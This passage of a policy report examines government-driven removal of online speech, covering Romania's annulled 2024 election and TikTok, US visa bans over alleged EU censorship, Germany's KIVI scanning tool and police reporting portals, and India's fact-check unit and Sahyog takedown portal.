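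Georgescu unsuccessfully asked a court to let the first result stand, and in March 2025 the authorities barred him from the rerun. The Central Electoral Bureau registered 12 of the 25 people who applied to stand. It refused two of the others under a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling that candidates must meet the conditions reflected in the presidential oath, according to the OSCE's *Romania, Repeat Presidential Election, 4 May 2025 Interim Report* (2025). Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, beat a nationalist in the runoff in May 2025.

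### The removal orders

In 2024 the election authority's demands had an uncertain legal basis. TikTok told the Commission that it was wary of the authority's "very informal approach" and of the potential for political influence. It said that when the authority gave legal arguments at all, it interpreted its powers very broadly. In one request, the authority objected that a post was disrespectful and insulted the PSD, a party in the governing coalition. In another, sent between the first round and the annulment, it demanded the removal of all material containing images of Georgescu. TikTok refused to delete private citizens' posts supporting him. These details come from extracts of TikTok's letters that the House Judiciary Committee chose to quote, but they are specific and TikTok wrote the letters at the time.

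Other demands had a better foundation. Some of the videos lacked the identifiers that Romanian campaign material must carry, and TikTok says it acted on these within 24 hours, according to SiliconANGLE (2024), but it blocked them only in Romania. The authority replied that the decision was binding outside Romania too, and the intelligence service complained that people abroad could still see the videos. The authority had a practical reason to want a wider block, since Romanians abroad can vote, but TikTok refused to block the videos worldwide.

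On 26 November 2024, 21 Romanian civil society organisations criticised TikTok, the Commission and the national Digital Services Coordinator for doing too little. They also condemned the authorities' haphazard attempts to restrict speech in disregard of the Digital Services Act, according to the DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (2024).

For the rerun, the government issued an emergency ordinance on political advertising that put the Central Electoral Bureau in charge of ordering removals. The bureau acted on complaints from citizens and parties, especially the nationalist party AUR, so the new power was not used only against nationalists. EPDE's *The inauthentic network industry on TikTok* (2025), a report by election monitors, explains that a complaint had to include the exact link to each post. If an account had 200 possibly illegal posts and the bureau received links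 to five, its decision did not cover the other 195. Organised networks could avoid removal entirely if nobody complained about them.

The Romanian news site G4Media reported in an angry commentary during the campaign that the bureau had issued 166 decisions in ten days against posts in which individuals gave their political opinions. The bureau had classed these people as "political actors", which subjected them to campaign rules. G4Media called this a misreading of European law. If its account is right, the bureau applied the wrong legal category, which would have led to wrongful removals even if it had understood every post correctly. EDMO (2025) noted that the bureau also restricted parties without a candidate from producing material for or against the candidates.

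Under the Digital Services Act, an order must tell the author how to contest it. But winning an appeal after the vote is almost useless to someone who wanted to urge people to vote for a candidate. Complaining to the platform doesn't help much either, because the platform is only carrying out the bureau's decision.

### Who was behind the TikTok campaign

On 7 December 2024, a day after the annulment, TikTok told the Commission that it had neither found nor received evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts associated with Georgescu's campaign. It had found three covert influence operations around the election, none run from Russia. The only one that promoted Georgescu operated from Romania and had fewer than 2,000 followers.

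TikTok was defending itself against a possible fine, and its other disclosures are less reassuring. It has reported a fake-engagement network of 27,217 accounts, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections*. That is close to the size the intelligence services described, though a count of accounts doesn't show who paid for them. In November 2024, TikTok also removed 11 accounts that targeted Romanian and Moldovan audiences and that it believed were associated with the Russian state outlet Sputnik, though so few accounts could hardly have decided an election.

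There is better evidence of hidden money and coordination inside Romania. By late December 2024 the press was reporting that the tax authority had found that the centre-right National Liberal Party paid for an influencer campaign that helped Georgescu. The House committee treats this as the whole explanation, but there was at least one other suspected funder. VSquare later reported that real activists had coordinated on Telegram and Discord, and that sponsors had paid influencers to spread the content. Prosecutors charged one alleged sponsor, Bogdan Peșchir, with 265 counts of voter bribery totalling $879,000. They also charged Georgescu with six offences, none of which concerned the TikTok campaign itself.

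The evidence is fairly strong that somebody secretly organised and paid for part of Georgescu's online support, but much weaker that Russia directed it. The intelligence documents suggested links to Russia, which neither TikTok's findings nor the bribery charges establish.

The Commission has not concluded its case against TikTok. In April 2025 Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told members of the European Parliament that TikTok had set up a task force and improved its detection and labelling of political content before the rerun. In October 2026, almost two years after opening the case, the Commission was still asking TikTok for evidence, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). It could fine TikTok for managing risks badly without ever deciding who ran the campaign, which is the question most Romanians care about.

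### The charge of censorship

In *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025), the Republican majority on the US House Judiciary Committee first accused the EU of using the Digital Services Act to censor lawful speech. Its second report, in February 2026, is mostly about pressure on platforms to change their worldwide rules but also covers elections. It says that the fact-checkers in the rapid response system are politically biased, that the Commission's approval gives them an incentive to flag Eurosceptic opinions, and that their requests almost exclusively target the ruling party's opponents.

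The Romanian emails give this some support. One post that Funky Citizens flagged claimed that the establishment had cancelled the election because Georgescu stood in the way of its plans to start a war. The war plans are invented, but the accusation about the establishment's motives is political opinion, and courts and voters were still arguing over the annulment. Funky Citizens copied Commission officials into its emails. The officials did not flag anything themselves, but a platform under investigation would notice that they were copied in. The committee also reports that, in December 2024, TikTok told the Commission it would restrict content with the terms "coup" and "war" for 60 days. That filter would restrict posts by many people who simply thought the annulment was a coup.

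The committee's best evidence comes from Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023. Four days before the vote, the Commission sent TikTok a spreadsheet of at least 63 "problematic" accounts. According to the spreadsheet's notes, one account "supports Communist party of Slovakia" and another probably complied with TikTok's rules. In response, TikTok banned 19 accounts and found that 16 had few or no violations, including some satirical accounts about politics. The spreadsheet closely resembles the Global Engagement Center's lists, except that the Commission was also TikTok's regulator, since the Digital Services Act had become enforceable against the largest platforms a month earlier. The rapid response system did not yet exist, and its current rules would forbid the Commission from sending such a list through it.

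Other parts of the report are less careful. The committee says that the Commission made the Dutch interior ministry a trusted flagger under the Digital Services Act before the 2023 Dutch election. But national coordinators award that status, so the ministry probably had a place in TikTok's own scheme instead. The Hungarian case fits the committee's suspicion of a bias against Eurosceptics better than its claim of a bias towards whoever governs, because flaggers there reported adverts for the government's "National Petition" and pages that echoed the governing party's message.

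The Commission dismissed the second report as "pure nonsense" (Nuttall, 2026, *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference*). The committee's Democrats had answered the first report in *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)*, arguing that the Act makes companies remove illegal content much as American law does for child abuse images and pirated works. This is a good answer on notices and orders, but it doesn't explain the Slovak spreadsheet, which listed accounts that even its compilers thought were within the rules.

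### The visa bans

The Trump administration made the accusation of censorship a basis for restricting visas. In May 2025 Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, announced visa restrictions for foreign officials responsible for censoring Americans. In December the State Department told consular officers to check whether applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies often use, had worked in fact-checking, content moderation or "trust and safety", and to pursue a refusal if they had.

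On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching the Digital Services Act's transparency rules. On 23 December Rubio barred five Europeans from the United States. One was Breton, who as commissioner had warned Elon Musk in 2024 that X would face penalties if it did not curb illegal content. The others were Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, the German trusted flagger. Ahmed, who was living in the United States as a permanent resident, obtained a court order against his detention.

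On 14 July 2026 a federal judge, James Boasberg, suspended the policy while a lawsuit by researchers continues. *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), his ruling in the US District Court for the District of Columbia, found that the policy probably violates the First Amendment by penalising research and advocacy on the basis of viewpoint. The government wanted the suspension to cover only the coalition's members, but the order has no such limit. Boasberg did not rule on any individual ban, and he left room for action against a foreign official who uses state power to suppress speech in the United States. That distinction matters for Breton, who had such power when he wrote to Musk, while the four campaigners could only publish, complain and persuade. The policy was meant to oppose censorship, but it is itself an example of censorship creep, because Rubio presented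 it as a response to foreign officials and within seven months it had been extended to the CVs of job applicants.

### What speed costs

During an election campaign, platforms cannot undo the effects of removing disinformation too late or wrongly removing a legitimate post. The most widely seen Kutyakalandok advert reached 158,687 accounts, and taking it down did not undo that exposure. A Romanian whose post about a candidate was wrongly removed in the last week could get it back after the vote, too late to influence voters.

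Mistaken removal is more likely for some kinds of post than for others. A reviewer can check in minutes whether a paid advert names its sponsor or repeats a video that the platform has already banned, and an advertiser whose advert is stopped by mistake loses a day or two of publicity. Mistakes are more likely with a private person's unpaid opinion, and nobody else can make up for the lost speech. Romania's bureau applied fast removal to both, although it makes sense for such adverts and very little sense for private opinions.

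When an authority orders removals during a campaign, appeals have to be as fast as the orders. Hungary shows that courts can work at this pace. Its supreme court decides election disputes within particularly short deadlines and its rulings are final, according to the media regulator NMHH. NMHH has no power to identify disinformation or order its removal.

Romania's annulment was the fastest and least reversible of these decisions. The court cancelled a national vote two days after the public first saw the intelligence, and a day before TikTok told the Commission it had seen no evidence for the central claim. If the intelligence was right, waiting might have let a covert campaign decide the presidential election. But the first-round result was already void when the reports about the National Liberal Party's money appeared later that month.

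## Germany: an AI scanner and reporting portals that lead to the police

Meta and TikTok often rejected the flags that monitors sent them before the Hungarian election. In Germany, many flags go to the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA), whose staff assess whether the author of a post has committed a crime. State media regulators refer content found by KIVI, an AI tool that searches more than 10,000 websites and profiles a day. Members of the public report content through online portals, whose staff refer what they think is criminal. From January 2024 to June 2025, two of these portals sent 85% of the reports that reached the BKA's office for such cases, and all the media regulators together sent 10%.

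### How KIVI works

Germany has 14 media authorities, which its 16 states set up to supervise private broadcasters. The law limits government influence over them, and most of their money comes from the fee that households pay for public broadcasting. In Baden-Württemberg, the fee supplies €12.5 million of the authority's €17.6 million budget, according to *Überwachung von Internetinhalten durch die Landesanstalt für Kommunikation (LFK) und andere Medienanstalten* (Klecker, 2026), a parliamentary question from the right-wing AfD party.

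The media authority in North Rhine-Westphalia commissioned a feasibility study in 2019, and the Berlin company Condat began building the tool, KIVI, the next year. The name combines KI, the German abbreviation for AI, with the Latin *vigilare*, "to be vigilant". All 14 media authorities now use it. The steps below come from the Landesanstalt für Medien NRW's *How We Use Artificial Intelligence to Combat Hate Speech*, the Thüringer Landesregierung's *Thüringer Landesmedienanstalt und Nutzung von KIVI* (2026) and the Landesregierung Schleswig-Holstein's *Vorbereitung eines Neunten Staatsvertrags zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2026).

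1. KIVI searches public websites and social media for keywords and copies what it finds, a technique known as scraping.
2. If a page looks suspicious, the tool also searches the pages it links to, and then the pages those link to.
3. The software assigns each find to a category, such as hate speech, violence or pornography. An Amazon service analyses the images, and Amazon servers in Dublin process the results. Staff can have disturbing pictures blurred before they open them.
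4. An employee checks each suspected violation.
5. If the employee confirms it, the case goes to the authority's lawyers, who decide what to do about the person or company responsible. Unconfirmed finds go back into the tool, so that it can learn from its mistakes.
6. The authority refers suspected crimes to the BKA, which makes its own assessment, tries to work out where the author lives and passes the case to the police of that state.

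KIVI searches for content that German law bans outright, such as the symbols of unconstitutional organisations, incitement to hatred, Holocaust denial, glorification of violence and illegal pornography. It is not allowed to search closed groups. KIVI itself does not make legal decisions or send anything to anyone.

Following links raises precision because pages linked from a neo-Nazi channel have a higher base rate of banned symbols than pages picked at random. It also brings people into the scan because of who linked to them, much as the Global Engagement Center picked accounts because of whom they followed. In KIVI's case, the link only determines which pages the tool checks, and a post must still appear to break the law before anyone flags it.

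### How many of the hits are right

By the summer of 2026 KIVI had identified about 130,840 potential violations, according to the association of media regulators. *Landesmedienanstalten durchsuchen Internet mit KI-Tool und leiten Ergebnisse an den Verfassungsschutz weiter* (Wagner, 2026), another AfD parliamentary question, repeats the figure from press reports. The regulators use "potential" for what the software detects before anyone has reviewed it, so the figure probably counts unreviewed flags. It also covers every category, including pornography, so it doesn't show how many political posts KIVI has flagged.

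If the count began when all the authorities adopted the tool in 2022, it averages about 80 hits a day, or fewer than six for each authority. People can read that many properly, unlike the 58,500 that the reviewer had in the earlier worked example.

The published figures do not include the share of hits that reviewers confirm, which is the tool's precision. The closest figure is from a brochure by the Landesanstalt für Medien NRW (2025), which states that the authority has checked more than 11,600 violations found with KIVI since 2021 and reported them to the BKA. Dividing that by 130,840 gives about 9%, but the result means very little because the 11,600 appears to cover one state and the 130,840 all of them, and the two counts end at different dates. Reviewers can also confirm violations that are not reported to the police, such as a pornographic site without age checks.

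The figure of 11,600 is hard to reconcile with the BKA's records. All the media regulators together sent the police office about 204 reports a month in 2024 and early 2025, and at that rate 11,600 reports would take almost five years. Either the regulators once sent many more reports a month, or the brochure counts something other than reports.

Thuringia's figures are much smaller. Its regulator sent 20 cases straight to the state's chief prosecutor between 2022 and 2024, 16 of which KIVI had found, according to the Thüringer Landesregierung's *„Künstliche Intelligenz vigilare“ (KIVI)* (2026). Another 46 cases from media regulators reached the state's police through the BKA in four years. The regulators' reviewers record in the tool whether they have confirmed a hit, so calculating the confirmed share for each category should take an afternoon.

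### Where disinformation comes in

KIVI searches for Holocaust denial, a false claim that is itself a crime in Germany, but not for disinformation in general, because most of it is legal. Reviewers do not have to investigate whether the Holocaust happened, so they can judge denial about as easily as a banned symbol.

The regulators use the word more loosely when they describe their work. *Youth protection organisations report high numbers of checks and complaints* (Etteldorf, 2025) summarises a report in which the regulators' commission for the protection of minors names hate, incitement and disinformation as the dominant themes online. The commission handled 553 online cases in the two years to February 2025, up from 99 in the previous two years. Most concerned incitement, banned symbols or Holocaust denial. The commission attributes the increase mainly to better cooperation and to tools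 such as KIVI, so the rise in cases doesn't necessarily mean that hatred has increased.

Media regulators also have power over lawful content. Germany's media treaty, an agreement between the states, requires professional online outlets that regularly cover news or politics to work with journalistic care. In 2026 the North Rhine-Westphalian authority told the company of the podcaster Benjamin Berndt to rework an interview with the AfD politician Björn Höcke and add explanations, according to NachDenkSeiten's *Der Staat hat aus historischen Gründen nichts einzuordnen* (2026), an interview with a media lawyer on a site hostile to such interventions. Nothing suggests that KIVI found the episode. But the treaty amendment now before the states would let regulators use automated tools to look for any breach of the treaty. That wording seems wide enough to include careless reporting, which would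 let regulators legally use a scanner for illegal symbols to look for disputed factual claims as well.

### The report about domestic intelligence

Germany's domestic intelligence service, the Verfassungsschutz ("protection of the constitution"), has a federal office and one for each state. It monitors groups it considers extremist and can open a file on someone who has broken no law. Several state offices have classified their AfD branch as extremist, so the AfD, which asked most of the parliamentary questions about KIVI, has a direct interest in the answers.

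At the end of June 2026 the newspaper Welt reported that regulators were passing KIVI's results to these offices. An unnamed informant said this happened "under the table" and without an explicit legal basis. The association of media regulators did not expressly deny this. It told Welt that it cooperated "formally" with the institutions it needed for its legal task, and rejected the charge of comprehensive surveillance. Wagner's question collects what the states told the newspaper, and the Thüringer Landesregierung's *KIVI und der Verfassungsschutz* (2026) gives a formal answer to parliament.

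| State | What it said |
|---|---|
| Bavaria | The intelligence office and the media regulator exchange information when there is a reason to |
| Baden-Württemberg | The two are in "regular and close" contact |
| Hamburg | The intelligence office is a partner of the regulator in a network of authorities against right-wing extremism |
| Thuringia | No exchange of KIVI findings, no transfers, no shared network |
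| Others | Denied cooperation, or refused to answer on grounds of secrecy |

Three states confirmed contact, but none confirmed that KIVI's hits are shared. A regulator can discuss trends in extremist propaganda with an intelligence officer without handing over any names. The central allegation still depends on one anonymous person, so Wagner's title goes further than the evidence by stating it as fact.

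Thuringia's government gave the firmest denial, answering "no" to seven questions, including whether intelligence officers had supplied search terms or accounts for KIVI to look at. It was less clear about which kinds of KIVI data the law allows the regulator to give to intelligence services, replying that any necessary transfer would follow a case-by-case check under data-protection law. According to its companion paper, the regulator keeps no general statistics on what it passes to state authorities but documents transfers in individual case files.

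The regulators' privacy notice says that KIVI may process political opinions, religious beliefs and information about people's sex lives. Thuringia's government saw no reason to involve the state's data-protection commissioner in the transfers to prosecutors and police. It said that authors are usually not told at this stage because the material the regulator sends does not normally identify them conclusively. That is a fair reason for the regulator not to notify them, but the police later identify most of them.

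### A law for a tool already in use

The regulators have so far relied on their general power to supervise online services. The states announced in June 2025 that they would create a specific legal basis, and in December they submitted the rules to the European Commission. On 25 June 2026, days before Welt's article, the heads of the state governments approved the draft treaty. Its new section 109a would allow automated searches of text, images, audio and video, on conditions that the Schleswig-Holstein paper prints in full:

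- A person must check each hit without delay. If the reviewer doesn't confirm it, the regulator must delete the personal data at once, and after 30 days it must delete them even if nobody has looked.
- The tool may not run automated searches for a particular person's data.
- Regulators may use confirmed suspicions in their own proceedings, and may pass personal data to other authorities only where this is necessary to investigate and prosecute certain crimes. The draft forbids every other use.
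- Regulators must test the software before using it and regularly afterwards, publish a yearly report on the main results, and disclose the use of the tool to anyone they take action against.

The limit on use is the most valuable of these. The Verfassungsschutz does not prosecute anyone, so it is hard to see how a regulator could lawfully send it a hit. The crimes in question are those in the treaty on protecting minors in the media, which covers incitement and banned symbols but not insults to politicians. The 30-day rule would also keep a backlog of unchecked suspicions from becoming an archive.

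But the draft also extends the searches to content behind access restrictions, which KIVI does not search today, and does not say whether that means paywalls, age checks or private groups. It requires only "main" results in the yearly report, so a regulator could comply without ever publishing the share of hits that its reviewers rejected.

The states planned to sign the treaty by January 2027 and bring it into force on 1 August, but politics may disrupt that timetable. Before the state elections of September 2026, the AfD promised that its first act in government would be to terminate the media treaties, which would also affect the media regulators (Grimberg 2026, *Von Stoltenberg zur AfD in Sachsen-Anhalt*). On 17 November the states' broadcasting commission reportedly changed the draft so that it could take effect without every state parliament ratifying it (NachDenkSeiten 2026, *Geheimniskrämerei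 um Änderung des Medienstaatsvertrags auch ohne Sachsen-Anhalt*).

### The federal police's reporting office

The BKA's Central Reporting Office for Criminal Content on the Internet (ZMI) opened on 1 February 2022, when German law required large platforms to report certain criminal posts to the police. Officials expected about 250,000 reports a year and perhaps 150,000 new criminal cases, according to heise's *Almost all reports to the BKA are made by "trusted flaggers"* (2025). The office received only about 2,000 reports a month in 2024 and the first half of 2025, nearly all from German bodies that had already looked at the posts.

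The fullest account of its work is the Bundesregierung's *Transparenz, Kontrolle und Neutralität der externen Meldestrukturen im Umfeld der Zentralen Meldestelle* (2025), in which the federal government answers 33 questions from the AfD. It lists 36,015 reports between January 2024 and June 2025. Of those, 61% concerned posts on X. Added up over the six quarters, the senders were:

| Sender | Who runs it | Reports | Share |
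|---|---|---|---|
| Hessen gegen Hetze ("Hesse against hate") | The state of Hesse | 16,864 | 47% |
| REspect! | A youth foundation in Baden-Württemberg | 13,875 | 39% |
| Media regulators | 14 public authorities | 3,665 | 10% |
| The BKA itself, and platforms reporting threats to life under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act | | 1,215 | 3% |
| Prosecutors in Hesse and Munich | | 396 | 1% |

heise describes the first three as trusted flaggers, which is right only for REspect!. The Federal Network Agency, Germany's Digital Services Coordinator, had just approved it as the country's first when AfD members raised the matter in November 2024 (Renner, Frömming and colleagues (2024), in *Staatliche Zulassung sogenannter vertrauenswürdiger Hinweisgeber und außergerichtlicher Streitbeilegungsstellen zur Kontrolle von Meinungsäußerungen*, give the details). The three German bodies that later joined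 it, among them HateAid and vzbv, included neither Hesse's portal nor any media regulator.

According to the federal government, the reporting office treats trusted flaggers like any other partner, so the status has no bearing on the police. The status is often misunderstood. A question in the Thüringer Landesregierung's *Meldestelle „REspect!“ und registrierte Fälle in Thüringen* (2024) describes REspect! as approved to fight "hate" and "fake news", although a trusted flagger's notices may concern only illegal content.

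Anyone can use the REspect! form. It asks for the post's URL, a summary and a description, and for an email address only if the person wants a reply. Staff refer posts they consider criminal to the BKA, which brings in the state police, according to REspect! im Netz's *Kennzahlen 2025* (2026). The foundation stresses on the REspect! im Netz website (2021) that the portal is not a state service, but its referrals go to the same police officers as those from the state of Hesse.

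The reporting office used no AI when the government answered in August 2025. About 70 full-time staff worked there, though not only on these reports. They rated 30,873 reports as criminally relevant and 4,745 as not, and had yet to deal with the rest. The relevant share of rated reports, 87%, was far higher than the 52% among the American reports of child abuse images. The obvious reason is that people outside the police had screened the posts first. However, the share that the office filtered out rose from 6% in the first quarter of 2024 to 16% in the second quarter of 2025.

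The 87% rate counts a post as "relevant" if a BKA employee thought on a first reading that its author had committed a crime, so it doesn't measure how many posts were actually criminal. The prosecutor decides whether to investigate and the court whether to convict. The BKA learns of neither decision, because the government says that data economy, the principle of collecting no more data than necessary, rules out feedback from the states. The BKA does count the reports that specialist prosecutors in Hesse send back because they disagree with its rating. There have been 73 since 2021, none of them after 2023. No comparable count exists for cases that a prosecutor dropped after the BKA had called the post criminal.

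The government therefore measures the office by how often it can determine where a case belongs. The office identified either the responsible German state or a probable location abroad in 87% of the relevant cases, which matches the other figure only by coincidence. The rate was 94% for Facebook, 85% for X and 68% for Telegram, so a pseudonym on X may not protect a user.

The office now gives partners monthly feedback on how it rated their reports, and it compares their relevance rates for quality control. The government has not published those rates, which would let outsiders see whether Hesse's portal, REspect! or the regulators send the weakest cases.

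When the office considers a post criminal and the post is still online, it also passes the address to the media regulators, which can seek removal, including through orders under Article 9 of the Digital Services Act. A complaint submitted through a youth foundation's web form can therefore lead to both a police inquiry against the post's author and an order against the post.

### Does the office mostly hear about the right?

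On first assessment, the office classed 22,957 cases as right-wing and 233 as left-wing. It classed another 19,037 as "other", with smaller numbers for foreign and religious ideologies. heise assigns these totals to the 18 months from January 2024, but the government's paper gives them for June 2021 to July 2025. Brussels Signal reported that Martin Renner, the AfD politician behind the questions, called the gap between right-wing and left-wing cases "a frightening imbalance".

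Some of the imbalance follows from the law. Swastikas, Nazi slogans and Holocaust denial are crimes in Germany and come mostly from the far right, and banned symbols alone made up 41% of the cases that the office placed in a German state. The rest could come from what people post, who fills in a form, or what portal staff recognise as criminal. The counts don't show how much each of these contributes, for the same reason that suspension figures could not show whether Twitter was biased against Trump supporters.

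The classification is also provisional, because state police make the final one. In Hesse alone, police counted 412 left-wing cases of insulting or defaming politicians in 2025, up from 69 the year before (Polizei Hessen, 2026). The federal office counted fewer left-wing cases than that over four years, across all offences and all of Germany. Evidently, left-wing abuse of politicians exists but little of it passes through the reporting office.

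### Insulting a politician

The fastest-growing offence among the reports falls under section 188 of the criminal code, which covers insulting, maligning or defaming people in political life, down to local councillors. A simple insult carries a fine or up to three years in prison. The insult must be one that "is likely to significantly impede their public activities", as translated in Brussels Signal's *Germany sees record number of criminal insults against politicians* (2026).

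Defamation is close to disinformation because it can involve a false claim of fact, such as that a mayor took bribes, whereas an insult is an opinion. German law punishes such false claims more severely when they are about politicians. The first people to judge a flag, at the portal and then at the BKA, have to decide whether a rude post is satire, protected opinion or a lie, usually without seeing its context.

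Section 188 accounted for 16% of the cases that the office placed in Germany in the first quarter of 2024 and 45% in the second quarter of 2025, when there were 3,420 such cases. Insults made up about a quarter of all 6,241 reports received that quarter, but Brussels Signal took the 45% to mean that they were almost half.

Other published numbers differ because they count different things:

| Number | What it counts |
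|---|---|
| 3,009 in 2024; 3,218 in the first half of 2025 | Section 188 cases that the reporting office considered criminal and placed in a German state |
| 6,246 in 2025 | Section 188 reports that the office received |
| 4,439 in 2024; 4,792 in 2025 | Section 188 cases that police investigated, whoever reported them |

The second number comes from the BKA, as reported by the magazine Stern. The osna.fm headline *Germany Hits Record 6,246 Politician‑Insult Charges, Sparking Urgent Push for §188 Reform* wrongly calls the reports "charges". The third number comes from the police and shows the growth most clearly, from 1,404 cases in 2022 to more than three times as many in 2025. Politicians and their offices also complain to the police directly, so dividing one of these figures by another does not show how many investigations began with a portal.

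This growth is a less obvious case of censorship creep than the British one, because insulting a politician was already a crime and no official widened the office's remit to include it. But the states and the federal government had justified the office by pointing to hate crime, and by the middle of 2025 it was sending the state police more cases of insulted politicians than of banned symbols. In January 2026, the Bundestag voted down an attempt to abolish the offence.

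### From a meme to a house search

A pensioner in Bavaria shared a picture that called Robert Habeck, then vice-chancellor, a "moron". The portal Hessen gegen Hetze reported it, and police searched the man's home, according to Brussels Signal. Prosecutors later dropped the insult allegation, but in June 2025 a local court fined him for other posts that contained Nazi symbols. A search normally needs a judge's warrant, but it happens long before a trial and cannot be undone if the case fails.

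David Bendels, the editor of the Deutschland-Kurier, a paper close to the AfD, shared a doctored photograph of Nancy Faeser, then interior minister, that presented her as an enemy of free speech. A court in Bamberg gave him a suspended prison sentence in April 2025, and he appealed. Brussels Signal mentions him alongside the pensioner but does not say that a portal had reported him. Such a case depends largely on whether readers would think the picture was real. A prison sentence, even a suspended one, for a journalist who mocked the minister in charge of the federal police is hard to reconcile with the European Court of Human Rights' protection of ideas that offend, shock or disturb.

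Two notorious cases can't show how the thousands of others ended. Perhaps most of the reported insults were crude abuse of local councillors, who have no press office or bodyguards and may well give up politics because of it. That is the best argument for the offence. Figures on charges and convictions for each reporting route would test it, but the BKA does not have them.

### Hesse narrows its portal

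People could use Hessen gegen Hetze, or be reported by it, without living in Hesse. The portal usually couldn't determine where a post's author lived, according to the state government's answer to the Hessischer Landtag, the state's parliament. The reporting office or specialist prosecutors in Frankfurt had to find out. In effect, Hesse was paying to screen posts for the whole country.

In 2026 Hesse turned the portal into an advice centre for victims in Hesse. A rule based on the victim is at least workable, since people asking for help can say where they live. The change immediately reduced the number of reports reaching the police. The reporting office received 4,962 reports in the first half of 2026, down from 11,427 a year earlier, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *BKA*, an agency report based on Welt and another government answer to the AfD.

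According to the government's 2025 paper, Hesse's portal sent 6,424 reports in the first half of 2025. The total later fell by 6,465, so the portal can explain almost all of the drop. The other senders together sent 5,003 reports in the first half of 2025, almost exactly the number the office received from everybody in the later period, so their total hardly changed.

More than half of the referrals disappeared after one state government changed the terms of a web form. No law on speech changed, and Germans presumably did not become half as abusive online in a year. The earlier rise doesn't prove growing hatred or growing repression either, because in the second quarter of 2025 reports from Hesse's portal had doubled while those from REspect! had fallen by almost half.

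## India: the government fact-check unit and the Sahyog takedown portal

Indian officials and police officers write directly to the platform, which since February 2026 has had three hours to remove a post. In Germany, most posts that reached the federal police had already gone through a portal's staff, and a prosecutor still had to decide whether to act.

In 2023 India's central government adopted a rule that let it label posts about its own work as false, but the Bombay High Court struck the rule down. In October 2024 the government opened Sahyog ("cooperation"), a portal for takedown notices, which the Karnataka High Court upheld. Both systems rely on section 79 of the Information Technology (IT) Act, which shields platforms from liability for what their users post. A platform that loses this protection, known as safe harbour, may have to defend itself in court over its users' posts.

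### The fact-check unit

On 6 April 2023 the electronics and IT ministry amended the rules that platforms must follow to keep their safe harbour. The amendment required platforms to make reasonable efforts not to host information about the "business of the Central Government" that a government fact-check unit had identified as "fake, false or misleading", according to Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union's appeal on IT Rules 2023*. This applied even if the information broke no other law. Verfassungsblog's *Absolute Truths and Absolutist Control* (2024) predicted that the government would probably appoint all the unit's members.

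The stand-up comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and the Association of Indian Magazines challenged the rule. In January 2024 the two judges who heard the case disagreed, with Gautam Patel wanting to strike the rule down and Neela Gokhale wanting to uphold it. On 20 March, before a third judge had broken the tie, the government gave the fact-checking role to a unit of the Press Information Bureau, its press office. The Supreme Court suspended the unit the next day, according to JURIST's *India Supreme Court halts government fact-checking unit amid free speech concerns* (2024).

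In September 2024 the third judge, Atul Chandurkar, sided with Patel. He found the rule "vague and overbroad", according to Siasat's *Setback for Center as Bombay HC strikes down IT rules amendment*. "Misleading", for example, can describe a correct figure quoted without context. Bar & Bench's *Five reasons why Bombay High Court struck down IT Rules Amendment* explains that he also objected to the government being the final judge of "fake news" about itself. He expected a chilling effect on users and platforms. Newslaundry (2024) reported that he found the rule disproportionate and in breach of the constitutional guarantees of equality, free speech and personal liberty. The court then formally declared the rule unconstitutional by two votes to one.

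Better drafting might have fixed the vagueness, but neither better drafting nor better software could remove the conflict of interest. A government often has the best evidence about its own business, such as whether it has cancelled an exam, but it can publish that evidence without any power over platforms. The Press Information Bureau's fact-check account still posts on X.

The government appealed in December 2024. On 10 March 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but refused to suspend the ruling in the meantime (Bawa, 2026, *'Important Issue': Supreme Court Agrees To Hear Union's Challenge*). The government told the judges that it did not intend to curb humour, satire or criticism. When Kamra and the Editors Guild asked who would decide what was fake, the government answered "when we see it, we know it is fake", according to The Wire. With that answer it came close to conceding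 the point about vagueness, because a citizen can't know in advance what an official will recognise on sight.

### Two routes to a takedown

The Home Ministry's cybercrime centre set up Sahyog, according to Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026). By April 2025 the portal connected 65 online companies with officers from every state and seven central agencies, according to Drishti IAS, a civil service exam preparation site.

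Sahyog's legal basis is section 79(3)(b) of the IT Act. Under this clause, a platform loses safe harbour if it leaves a post up after a government tells it that the post is being used for an unlawful act. On paper, a Sahyog message is therefore a notice rather than an order, which would come under section 69A and its own procedure.

| | Section 69A | Section 79(3)(b), including Sahyog |
|---|---|---|
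| Who decides | A central ministry | Authorised officials and police officers, central or state |
| Grounds | A closed list, including national security and public order | Anything the sender considers unlawful |
| Check before removal | A government committee examines the request and can hear the author or platform, except in emergencies | None outside the sender's own chain of command |
| Check afterwards | A review committee | Since November 2025, a monthly review by a senior official |
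| If the platform refuses | Up to seven years in prison and a fine for those responsible | Loss of safe harbour |

The stricter route isn't very open either, because its rules keep requests confidential and all the reviewers work for the government. But officials must justify an order to someone else before a post is removed.

Until late 2025, junior officers could send notices under section 79(3)(b). X, which sued over the system, told the court about one marked "Confidential", in which a police inspector wrote that a post was "likely to create serious communal tension". The post stayed online, according to Dawn. According to the Press Information Bureau (2025), an October 2025 amendment, in force since 15 November, requires notices to specify the unlawful content and restricts the power to send them to officials of about joint secretary's rank and police officers from deputy inspector general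 upwards, which excludes inspectors.

The law firm Khaitan & Co (2025) points out that the amendment adds procedure without narrowing what officials can ask platforms to remove. The monthly review also takes place inside government. A correction made a month later would do little for someone who had posted a video of the previous day's protest.

### What officials ask platforms to remove

Outsiders can't say how many notices pass through Sahyog. Drishti IAS puts the total at 130 by April 2025. *Freedom of expression* (Root, 2025) reports just over 300 removal requests by agencies, district officials and police in the year to September 2025, based on disclosures under India's right-to-information law. *Blocked, never told why* (Surya and Usmani) reports that a more recent information request about Sahyog got no answer.

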